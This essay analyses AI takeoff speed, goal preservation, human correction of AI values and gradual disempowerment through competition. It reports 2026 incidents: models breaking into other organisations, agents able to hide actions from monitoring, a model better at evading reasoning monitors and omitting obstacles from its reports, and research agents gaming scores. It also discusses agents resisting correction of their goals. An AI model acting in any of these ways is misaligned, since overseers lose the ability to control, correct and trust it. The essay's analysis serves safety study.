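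With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an error tolerance of ε = 0.01 (illustrative values), the most the agent could achieve is 10. The worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.7 by the fiftieth, and all 10 by the sixty-seventh. The loss grows because the agent gives little weight to distant harm. If a change to itself will lose 1.7 units 49 steps from now, the agent counts it today as a mistake worth 0.01, which is small enough for it to make. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, loses at most about 0.016 out of a possible 100 by the fiftieth step.

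These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. They also find that the loss doesn't grow when the imperfection is in the agent's goals instead. If the agent always chooses the best action by its own slightly wrong goals, the loss never exceeds 2ε/(1−γ), where ε is now the size of the error in the goals. In the first example, that limit is 0.2 out of 10 at every step.

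### An agent that protects its goals

An agent with slightly wrong goals keeps them because changing them would usually make them harder to achieve. If a paperclip maximizer turned itself into a staple maximizer, there would be fewer paperclips. This suggests that a competent agent would pass its goals on exactly, so only the initial error would matter, whereas the copying model assumes that some detail is lost in each generation. If the first version captured 95% of the detail of human values, for example, the fiftieth would still have 95% under exact copying. If each new version lost 2% of the detail it inherited, the fiftieth would have about 35%.

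The argument that agents tend to preserve their goals is usually credited to a 2008 paper by Omohundro. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when it holds. The agent has to foresee how changing itself would affect its later behavior and judge the resulting future by its current goals. In their example, an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives full marks whatever happens. An agent that judges the future by its new goal makes the change and stops caring about chess, while one that judges by its current goal refuses because it would win fewer games.

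In a toy simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent could create successors with different reward functions. It avoided doing so whenever the difference would lead a successor to act against the original goal. Such an agent also has a reason to block any outside process that would corrupt its reward function.

Many learning systems don't meet the conditions, however. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that some choose actions based on past rewards without evaluating future scenarios, and that others don't predict how changes to themselves would affect their later actions. The AI may also learn a goal by which revising that goal counts as good. Exact preservation therefore describes an ideal planner better than it describes every system that might start a takeoff.

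Goal preservation also makes errors harder to repair. The AI would see restoring the missing 5% as making its current goals less likely to succeed. Developers could try to add a rule that limits the AI's effects on everything its goals omit, but the rule may not last. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) discusses a penalty that the AI calculates for its own large effects on the world, and warns that an agent will try to change any goal that isn't a proper utility function.

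In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky combined the two models. He expected a typical AI to begin by improving itself haphazardly, and its values might drift. Once it became intelligent enough to guarantee the effects of its own changes, its values would freeze forever. If each generation loses 2% and the freeze comes after ten generations, the AI keeps about 82% of the detail it started with (these numbers are also illustrative). Ten generations take ten weeks at one a week, or ten years at one a year. On this account, takeoff speed matters because it determines how much time people have before the freeze, after which they may be unable to correct anything. Speed would matter even if the AI copied its goals perfectly from the start.

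### Control by one project

An AI that resists correction does less damage if others can stop it or keep a fair share of the future. According to Hanson, one competitor is more likely to dominate the rest if each success makes the next one easier, and less likely to if rivals can copy each other's ideas or need each other's products. He noted that farming and industry spread power more widely than some earlier breakthroughs had, and he thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily.

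His test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer whose team built tools meant to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was far ahead of everyone else but came nowhere near taking over the world, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Yudkowsky answered that what matters most is how quickly a competitor's output makes the competitor more capable. Engelbart's tools helped his staff work but didn't improve their brains.

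If Yudkowsky is right, fast self-improvement makes lasting control by one project more likely. He also pointed out that whether a mind with overwhelming power orders anyone around depends on its goals. Lasting control removes a chance to correct mistakes, which is a loss only if mistakes have been made.

### Would a fast takeoff be less disruptive?

By contrast, Sarma's *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) argues that a hard takeoff should be less disruptive than a soft one if the first systems have the right values and keep them. He defines a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. Takeoff speed measures how quickly the AI becomes more intelligent, he says, although the phrase "intelligence explosion" makes people imagine violent changes in the world. He reasons that a more intelligent AI would act with more information,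 insight and skill.

The point about the two kinds of speed is correct, and the argument has some appeal. A long takeoff includes years when AI is powerful enough to upset the world but not wise enough to do it carefully. If AI will eventually be both kind and wise, getting there quickly would shorten that period.

But Sarma assumes that the first systems have the right values and stable goals, while the argument that speed is dangerous assumes that the first version will be incomplete. If the first systems already have the right values, goal protection is beneficial and nobody needs time to make corrections. Sarma accepts that people might be able to step in during a soft takeoff if the early systems were badly flawed. His conclusion can therefore be true without counting against the argument that speed is dangerous.

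Whether a fast takeoff is better than a slow one depends on how confident someone is that it will begin with the right values. Suppose that with the right values, the future is worth 1 after a fast takeoff and 0.9 after a slow one, because of the disruption. With the wrong values, the future is worth 0 after a fast takeoff, while a slow one gives people a 30% chance of fixing the problem and reaching 0.9, and is otherwise also worth 0. On these illustrative numbers, the fast takeoff is better only if the chance of starting with the right values is above about 73%.

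Sarma's account of the right values is also in tension with a fast takeoff. He follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell in saying that a machine should begin uncertain about human values and learn them by observing people's choices. During a takeoff that lasts an afternoon, people make very few new choices, and almost none about the options a superintelligence would create. The AI would have to rely on the existing record of human life, which is enormous but contains no evidence of how anyone reacts to things that have never happened.

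### Could AI do the checking?

The premise about checking compares the AI's speed with people's, but other AI systems could help with the checks. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks themselves. If checks become 100 times more frequent when the world changes 100 times faster, the AI changes no more between checks than before, so a short takeoff can still be controlled.

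How well this works depends on what the checks test. One kind tests whether a new AI has the same goals as the one before it. AI systems might do this very quickly, because they can compare the new system's goals with the earlier system's. In the copying example, good checks of this kind raise the surviving detail from 36% to 90%.

Another check is whether the goals included everything people care about in the first place. Comparing one generation with the next can't reveal a value that is missing from both. A checking system that learned about human values from the same incomplete material may have the same gap. Using several checkers with different training would help, as long as they don't all miss the same things.

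At some point people have to say whether the result is what they wanted, which limits the speed of the whole process. For example, if AI systems did nine-tenths of the checking 100 times faster and people did the remaining tenth at their usual pace, checking would become only about nine times faster overall. AI could reduce the human share by finding the few questions where people's answers would matter most. It could also wait for the answers, but that would slow the takeoff to the pace of the people answering.

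## Would a slow takeoff give people time to correct an AI's values?

A takeoff that lasts years or decades gives people longer to correct an AI's values, but the extra time isn't enough by itself. Someone has to notice a fault, someone has to know how to fix it, and the people in charge of the AI have to adopt the fix. If people have only, say, a 10% chance of noticing a fault, the chance of correcting it can't exceed 10%, even if a perfect fix exists and companies are eager to use it.

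### How extra time could help

A slow takeoff would put AI into everyday use well before superintelligence, so faults could show up in systems too weak to do lasting harm. For example, developers can notice that a chatbot flatters its users, a tendency that would matter much more in an AI advising a government. Engineers who move in small steps can also compare each new system with one they already understand.

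Extra time would also change who works on alignment. If takeoff is fast, the danger may never look much more obvious than it does now, and the few people who worried about it early will do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, companies run into alignment problems in products they want to sell, so they have commercial reasons to fix them. People who plan ahead can then concentrate on the faults that no product team would fix by default, such as those that appear only once an AI could get away with acting on them.

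Each generation of AI could help align the next by testing it, criticizing its answers and preparing its training material. This is most promising when ability grows without large jumps, because no system then has to supervise one far more capable than itself. A slow takeoff would also help governments, which usually regulate after something has gone wrong and need years to draft and enforce a law. Outsiders would have more chance to spot a dangerous project and step in, whereas in a fast takeoff the outcome depends on the competence of one team.

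Some people argue that takeoff should start sooner, because researchers learn more from a month with powerful AI than from a month without it, and because a long wait lets unused computing power pile up, which could make the eventual takeoff faster. Suppose, for example, that waiting adds six months before takeoff but shortens the takeoff itself by three months. Starting now is then better only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. But companies have limited control over takeoff speed, so one that hurries in the hope of a slow takeoff may get an early and fast one.

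A slow takeoff also has dangers, because a society that comes to depend on AI will be reluctant to switch it off. People have given up some harmful technologies, but usually when the damage was obvious, as with DDT's harm to birds of prey, or when they lost little by stopping. The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to limit recombinant DNA research, is a more encouraging example, but they worked in a small scientific field and AI is a very large business.

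Gradual progress can also make people overconfident. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's arithmetic by hand, so a calculator that was very occasionally wrong could mislead people for years. Developers who expect plenty of warning might release a risky system because no weaker system had shown the fault that worries their critics. Risk also adds up over small steps. Twenty steps that each have a 2% risk of disaster have a total risk of about 33%, slightly worse than one leap with a 30% risk (these figures are also illustrative). A slow takeoff still seems safer on the whole, provided people use the time to lower the risk of each step.

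### Faults that nobody notices

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the main objection with an example about air conditioners. A portable air conditioner with one hose takes air from the room, heats it and blows it out of the window. Warm outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose largely avoids this by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Yet single-hose models get excellent ratings on Amazon, because buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and don't notice the warm air coming in elsewhere. The design is still on the market after years of sales and thousands of reviews.

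The example isn't perfect, since engineers know about the leak and some buyers knowingly choose one hose because it is cheaper or easier to install. To that extent, people have noticed the fault and know a remedy but haven't adopted it. But Wentworth's main point doesn't depend on air conditioners. If developers run an AI and fix what goes wrong, they remove only the faults they can see. An AI that has learned to look honest to the people rating it would pass any number of rounds of this process.

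An obvious reply is that extra time is worth having if it offers some chance of exposing the last dangerous faults. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has five fatal faults that people could find, and that each one still hidden has a 50% chance of coming to light in any given year. Suppose also a 30% chance that the AI has no other fatal faults. The chance that people find everything fatal is then about 1% after one year, 26% after five years and 30% after ten, so most of the benefit comes in the first five years.

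Wentworth thinks the 30% is far too generous. He argues that many faults would escape any amount of trial and error, and that it would be a miracle if none of them were fatal. If the figure were 1%, even ten years would leave people with a 1% chance of success. He also expects trial and error to quickly find whatever faults it can find. He values time for developing mathematical tools for examining an AI's inner workings, but he thinks researchers can make nearly as much progress on those without powerful AI to experiment on. If he is right, the length of the takeoff matters little.

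He also doubts that AI could help with alignment early enough. Alignment research resembles other AI research, so he expects AI to become good at both at about the same time, which is when he expects a fast takeoff to begin. But AI could do half the work in both fields before it could do all the work in either one. A leading project could also use its AI for alignment first, especially if that work needed less computing power.

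### Noticing what is wrong

AI systems caused several serious incidents in 2026 while still well short of superintelligence, so the year offers a partial test of both views. On July 21, the developer OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations during tests. Anthropic found three cases in a review of 141,000 test runs. Google's cases dated from May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after a newspaper asked.

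These incidents support the idea that weaker systems can reveal dangerous behavior before it does irreversible harm. Once one case became public, other companies disclosed similar ones. But Hugging Face had a reason to look for an intruder and to complain when it found one. An AI that gave slightly too little weight to freedom or friendship might never cause an incident that anyone could report.

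Even visible kinds of misbehavior were easy to miss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, had also reviewed the company's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

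Noticing that an AI's values are wrong may also get harder as AI improves. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it said that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time.

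His inference is reasonable, though a model could recognize a test and still behave the same way. If he is right, each extra year helps less than the one before. In the example with five hidden faults, if the yearly chance of finding each one drops from 50% to 20%, the chance of success after five years drops from 26% to about 4%.

### Finding a remedy

After the summer, OpenAI noticed its next problem in time. On September 28, it said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how the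 model reported its work to users.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. According to the findings that Mowshowitz quotes, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That sounds like one of the problems that had held up GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on the version OpenAI shelved. But OpenAI did not completely fix the problem in those seven weeks, even though it had seen it clearly.

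AI may be able to find remedies faster than people can. To test this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, revealing private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to correct it by retraining a much smaller model.

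The agents read earlier research and one another's results, proposed methods, and trained the small model for about half an hour at a time. A separate evaluator scored each result on three to five benchmarks (standard tests of the fault). The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero even if it did well on the others. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

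For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced bad behavior in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people had no chance to test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

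Another experiment came closer to having one generation align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The result is impressive for so little data, but the audit covered only the same ten faults, and the gap in ability between the two models was small.

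These results weaken Wentworth's claim that AI will help with alignment too late. The agents did useful alignment work in 2026 for about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. But the agents worked on faults that people had already noticed and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault is unknown and has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also found that training against a single benchmark did not produce a fix that carried over to other tests. Some faults may also appear only during tasks that last for days, which would slow experiments and could let alignment fall behind ability.

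Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, they resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

AI agents that do alignment research could mislead people even if they are honest. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research involves questions on which human judgment is unreliable, such as whether good test results will carry over to a much more capable AI. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people are worst at catching. Some will also be mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. For instance, an agent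 might give a test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

A large amount of evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a fault. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a 5% chance that they share a mistaken assumption that would make all of them miss it, the chance rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high. AI agents with the same training may well share assumptions, so a thousand reports from them could be much weaker evidence than a thousand reports from people who disagree with one another.

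Bowkis and colleagues compare this with physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, and experiments eventually helped change their minds. With AI, a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. So far companies have had chances to learn from their errors, as they did last summer. They will have those chances only while the systems that escape are too weak to stop people from regaining control.

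### Adopting the remedy

Companies can lengthen a takeoff by slowing down, and two of the leading ones did so briefly in 2026. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. This was the company's second halt in three months, and the first followed the Hugging Face incident (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

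During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research systems, then repaired the weaknesses they found and tightened its restrictions on internet access. These changes mostly improve containment. They make it harder for an AI with bad values to do damage, which may give people longer to correct it, but they don't change what the AI is trying to do. Outside checks also lagged behind. When METR and Redwood Research published their findings, they had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed all the problems they found that affected its production safeguards.

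Anthropic slowed down even though no particular incident forced it to. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the first stage of training for its next model would start in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the six-week delay "substantial" and said Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. The company has moved dozens of engineers from work on its models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects are continuing.

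Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to research more capable successors. Alignment and security research are exempt, so the new model can help with correction during those two weeks. This is a modest version of the idea that a leading project could use its AI for alignment first. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, that nobody outside the company can check when training would otherwise have begun, and that Anthropic kept releasing products. The objection about checking is fair, although the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run, and lying to them would carry legal risk.

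Competition limits how long a company will wait. According to WPXI, Amodei says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than a year. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have said some of their unreleased models are more capable and harder to control. Neither company had suspended all new releases in response.

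People also disagree about how much time would be enough. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei's November essay says the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If developers mostly know what to do and need to do it more carefully, a few months could help a great deal. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument.

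Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research. He says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If that meant, say, five years, Anthropic's six weeks would be about 2% of it. No American company has a lead that long, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. President Trump agreed with China's leader in September to share information on the dangers of AI, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

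## Could human values be lost gradually through competition?

A developer that slows down to correct its AI's values may fall behind one that doesn't. If that keeps happening, human values could lose their influence on the future even if no AI ever seizes power. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this might happen.

In one of Bostrom's stories, people copy their minds onto computers, and the copies discover that they can buy abilities instead of having them. A mind pays one firm for arithmetic and another for language, and eventually hires a third to run its life. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so over time they lose out. The result could be an economy far more intricate than today's in which nobody is conscious. In the other story, the workers are conscious, but the ones that prosper do nothing except dull, repetitive work,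 and jokes, friendship and music disappear.

Bostrom argues against being confident that evolution will keep producing things worth having, though he doesn't predict either outcome. He notes that people today live in unusual conditions. Wealth has grown faster than population for two centuries, partly because people want few children and children take so long to raise. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly. If nothing limited the copying, average income would fall to roughly what it costs to keep a mind running, and a mind that spent anything on music would have less left for survival.

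The AI safety writer Wei Dai makes a similar point about the people who build AI. He expects AI capabilities to advance in spurts as developers adopt new designs, and much safety work can't start until a design exists. After each spurt, developers who care what their AI values have to stop and work out how to control the new design. Others deploy it straight away, because they don't look far ahead or because the values they want to pass on are simple. Even a short delay matters when AI systems are easy to copy. If copies double every two weeks (an illustrative rate), a developer that waits a month will have a quarter as many as its rival. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successors is a small real example.

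The complexity of human values makes this worse. They are hard to write down and hard to check for in a successor, unlike a goal such as "make as much money as possible", so an agent that wants to pass them on intact has more to do before each step. Dai concludes that careful people could keep everything they own on Earth and still end up with a tiny share of the universe, and that only a singleton could prevent this. Carlsmith's talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, considers the extreme case of "locust-like" values, which aim only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He thinks the problem is hardest if good values are at an inherent disadvantage against values like these.

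Some safety work pays for itself, because customers want AI that does what they ask. Dai's argument requires only that care costs more than it earns on average, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how ordinary institutions could stop serving people without anyone planning it. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a government without it.

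Most people have money to spend mainly because somebody wants their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. If AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere, along with the influence that comes from spending it. Firms that require human approval for every decision will be slower than firms that don't. People will also spend less on learning skills that AI seems likely to take over, which will make them easier to replace.

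In the milder version of this future, people stay rich through shares or government payments while more and more of the economy works toward ends that nobody chose. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even as output booms. Owning shares may not be enough protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of those families stayed comfortable for generations, which fits the milder version better.

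Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to disappear with them, but this limit would not apply if AI systems could keep spreading an idea among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see a harmless early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data for later models, and a short prompt could then bring out the same character in other companies' systems.

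Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A state that lived on AI revenue and used AI police would need them much less. States that live on oil money are a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for a fairly high standard of living and citizens have little say in government. Those two countries suggest that people can lose influence long before their standard of living falls.

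These institutions may not keep one another in check. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and uses the money to support everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the trouble starts in culture, because people form the values there that they later use to govern the economy and the state. It offers social media as evidence that algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust, but it cites a 2014 book chapter, which is thin support for such a large claim.

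The process could begin before AI can work alone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people working unaided will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams outperform them but produce work that reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

Human values could be lost this way even if no AI had bad values. Each system could do exactly what its user asked, so correcting AI systems one at a time wouldn't prevent the loss. The figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite don't yet show it happening, since labor kept its share of output through a century of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to other work, whereas AI may be able to do that work too.

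### How fast could selection work?

A small handicap can have a large effect if it lasts for enough generations. In an illustrative example, half of a population of AI agents care about human values and half don't. Caring slows growth slightly, so in each generation the agents that care leave 99 descendants for every 100 that the others leave. After *n* generations, the ratio of agents that care to agents that don't is 0.99^*n*. The agents that care make up 27% of the population after 100 generations, 12% after 200, and 1% after about 457.

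The table shows how long caring agents take to fall from half the population to 1%. The number of years depends on the length of a generation, which is the time the population takes to replace itself.

| Length of a generation | Caring costs 0.1% | Caring costs 1% | Caring costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 115,000 years | 11,400 years | 1,090 years |
| 1 year | 4,590 years | 457 years | 44 years |
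| 1 month | 383 years | 38 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 week | 88 years | 8.8 years | 10 months |
| 1 day | 12.6 years | 15 months | 6 weeks |

At the pace of human generations, a 1% handicap takes about as long to do this as people have been farming. If a generation lasts a week, it takes less than nine years. The loss depends on how many generations pass, and even a slow takeoff can include many. After a 20-year takeoff, caring agents make up 45% of the population if generations last a year, but only 8% if they last a month. Competition could also continue long after the takeoff.

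Being rare at first delays careless agents surprisingly little. If only one agent in a million is careless at the start, careless agents need about 1,830 generations to reach 99% of the population, only four times as long as if they had started at half.

Caring agents can grow in number even as their share of the total shrinks. Suppose careless agents grow by 3% per generation and caring ones by 1.97%, which is the same 1% handicap. After 457 generations, caring agents are only 1% of the total, but there are about 7,400 times as many of them as at the start. Bostrom distinguishes this from dying out, but he still considers it a disaster, because the careless agents use up resources that could have gone to something worthwhile. Once there is no room left to expand, the number of caring agents falls along with their share.

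In the model, agents never change their minds. If instead 1 in 200 careless agents came to care in each generation, and no caring agents stopped caring, the two groups would stay equal in size. Persuasion could therefore cancel a small handicap, but only if it continued for as long as the competition did.

### A smooth takeoff with fairly kind AI

Some people expect even a smooth takeoff to end most biological human life within decades. One version of this argument makes several optimistic assumptions, along with some less hopeful ones:

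- Governments can't agree to halt AI or to manage the takeoff together.
- The first superintelligences are probably somewhat kind.
- Experiments on AI near human level are a reasonably good guide to how slightly more capable systems will behave.
- Defensive systems stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively, and Earth becomes a protected zone with something like property rights.
- Nobody fully solves alignment, so there is never a superintelligence that people can trust to keep them safe permanently.

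One argument is that competition could erode human values because digital minds are easy to copy and edit, and at least a few lineages will want to take as much as they can. With no authority over them all, those lineages will multiply until they have used up the solar system's spare resources, and then they will want what others have. The early AI systems may be kind, but their successors would have to stay kind through what amounts to thousands of years of history at digital speed. Mild kindness may not help much anyway, since people with ordinary human sympathies drove Native Americans off their land and fought wars to keep selling opium in China.

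On this account, most biological humans die, or slowly die out, within about 10 to 80 years. Others might upload themselves without entirely wanting to, or give up their humanity faster than they would like. The argument's author is only moderately confident in it and thinks 80 years is far too long.

With a 1% handicap, the 457 generations in the selection example fit into 10 to 80 years only if each lasts between about 8 and 64 days. That is plausible for software, and a larger handicap would allow longer generations. The inference that a small share would mean death is weaker. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so people could live well on a tiny share of the solar system if stronger agents left that share alone. Whether they would depends on how long property rights and kindness last, which can't be determined from the size of the shares.

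Another reply is that nobody can plan this far ahead. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have foreseen its use in mills and ships, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. A detailed plan made then for a permanently good future would have failed. This is a good reason to distrust detailed plans, but it doesn't make the bad outcome less likely.

### When people can change what they want

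Values could also change beyond recognition without competition, even if every AI served people faithfully. Superintelligent AI would probably bring very persuasive media, drugs that adjust particular desires, genetic engineering, and devices connected to the brain. People could then change what they want much faster than culture changes it now. AI systems that aimed to satisfy human wishes would follow each change and influence the next, so those wishes would not give them a fixed target.

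People might change their own values gradually, agreeing to each step beforehand, even if nobody at the start would have agreed to the whole sequence. They could begin by removing cruelty, then make themselves more patient, then less attached to their families because the attachment seemed unfair to strangers. After a hundred such steps, their values might have almost nothing in common with ours. One person who worries about this guesses, without using a model, that the chance of it happening is roughly 50%.

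The usual objection is that a superintelligence that shared human values would foresee this gradual loss. It might warn people, slow the changes down, or at least refuse to help with those that earlier generations would have hated. That seems right if its goal includes what people would accept on reflection, but it is much less clear if its goal is to serve whatever people want at the time.

Some people would make terminal values permanent and let instrumental ones change as people learn. But people often can't tell which of their values are terminal, and a rule that made the wrong ones permanent would preserve their prejudices too.

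### Competing now and caring later

An agent that cares about human values doesn't have to act on them immediately. It could grow as fast as its rivals, then use the resources it gained for friendship and art once the competition was over. If every such agent did this, caring about human values wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage while the competition lasted.

But the agent would have to keep its values through every upgrade, and checking them takes effort. A rival that doesn't care what its successors value can skip the checks, try riskier designs and send out copies freely. If the checks reduce growth by 0.1% per generation, caring agents still fall from half the population to 1%, but this takes about 4,590 generations, compared with 457 if the reduction is 1%. Patience could therefore delay the decline a great deal, though it wouldn't end the selection against caring agents.

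The race also has to end with the patient agents still holding what they won, and they have to be patient from early on. The first capable AI systems may be as short-sighted as people, in which case many generations of selection could pass before any agent could carry out such a plan. Patience also does little for people alive today, who may not be able to wait.

### Agreeing to stop

If competition is destroying things that many agents care about, those agents have a reason to agree to end it. Bostrom thinks advanced minds might be able to inspect one another and commit permanently to an alliance, which people can't do. Agents that care about human values could then bargain for a guaranteed place in the winning coalition.

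This requires reliable ways to check promises and a coalition strong enough to stop outsiders who keep competing. The coalition also has to form early. If the parties divide the future according to what they hold when it forms, caring agents in the selection example get about 47% of the future if that happens after 10 generations and 27% if it happens after 100. If each generation lasts a week, 100 generations take less than two years.

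In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers how to avoid a future that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a change that spread through competition rather than by choice. He thinks a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future in principle, and that it is hard to see how to prevent one without any of them. If defense were easy enough, a community could ignore its rivals and live as it liked, but they could still take any part of the universe it did not already hold.

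### Limiting competition by law

Bostrom would prefer to make caring financially worthwhile. Governments could ban the most dangerous kinds of agent, but banning everything that outcompetes people would sacrifice a lot of useful work. Taxing such agents and subsidizing worthwhile lives would sacrifice less. In the selection example, if the two groups start at equal size and each agent has the same resources, a tax of 0.5% per generation on careless agents, paid to caring ones, exactly cancels the 1% handicap.

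The law has to cover nearly everyone, though. Suppose one country adopts this tax and a rival of the same size contains only careless agents. The first country now grows 0.5% less per generation, and its share of their combined resources falls from half to 1% in about 917 generations. A local tax only doubles the time. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution, although he allows that it could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers. He also warns that a singleton could become a permanent, global oppressive regime.

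*Position: Token Taxes* argues that governments must tax AI while they still need their citizens, because they will have little reason to do so later. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections may continue, but they expect votes to count for less if AI systems draft laws, advise politicians and carry out policies. They think limits on AI influence would mostly be stopgaps, because companies and countries would gain more from evading them as AI became more useful.

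Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this underestimates people. He says gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that slows things down, such as protest and political conflict. He argues that expectations can change what happens, just as a rumor of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. If enough people expect AI to push them aside, they may fight it while they still have power.

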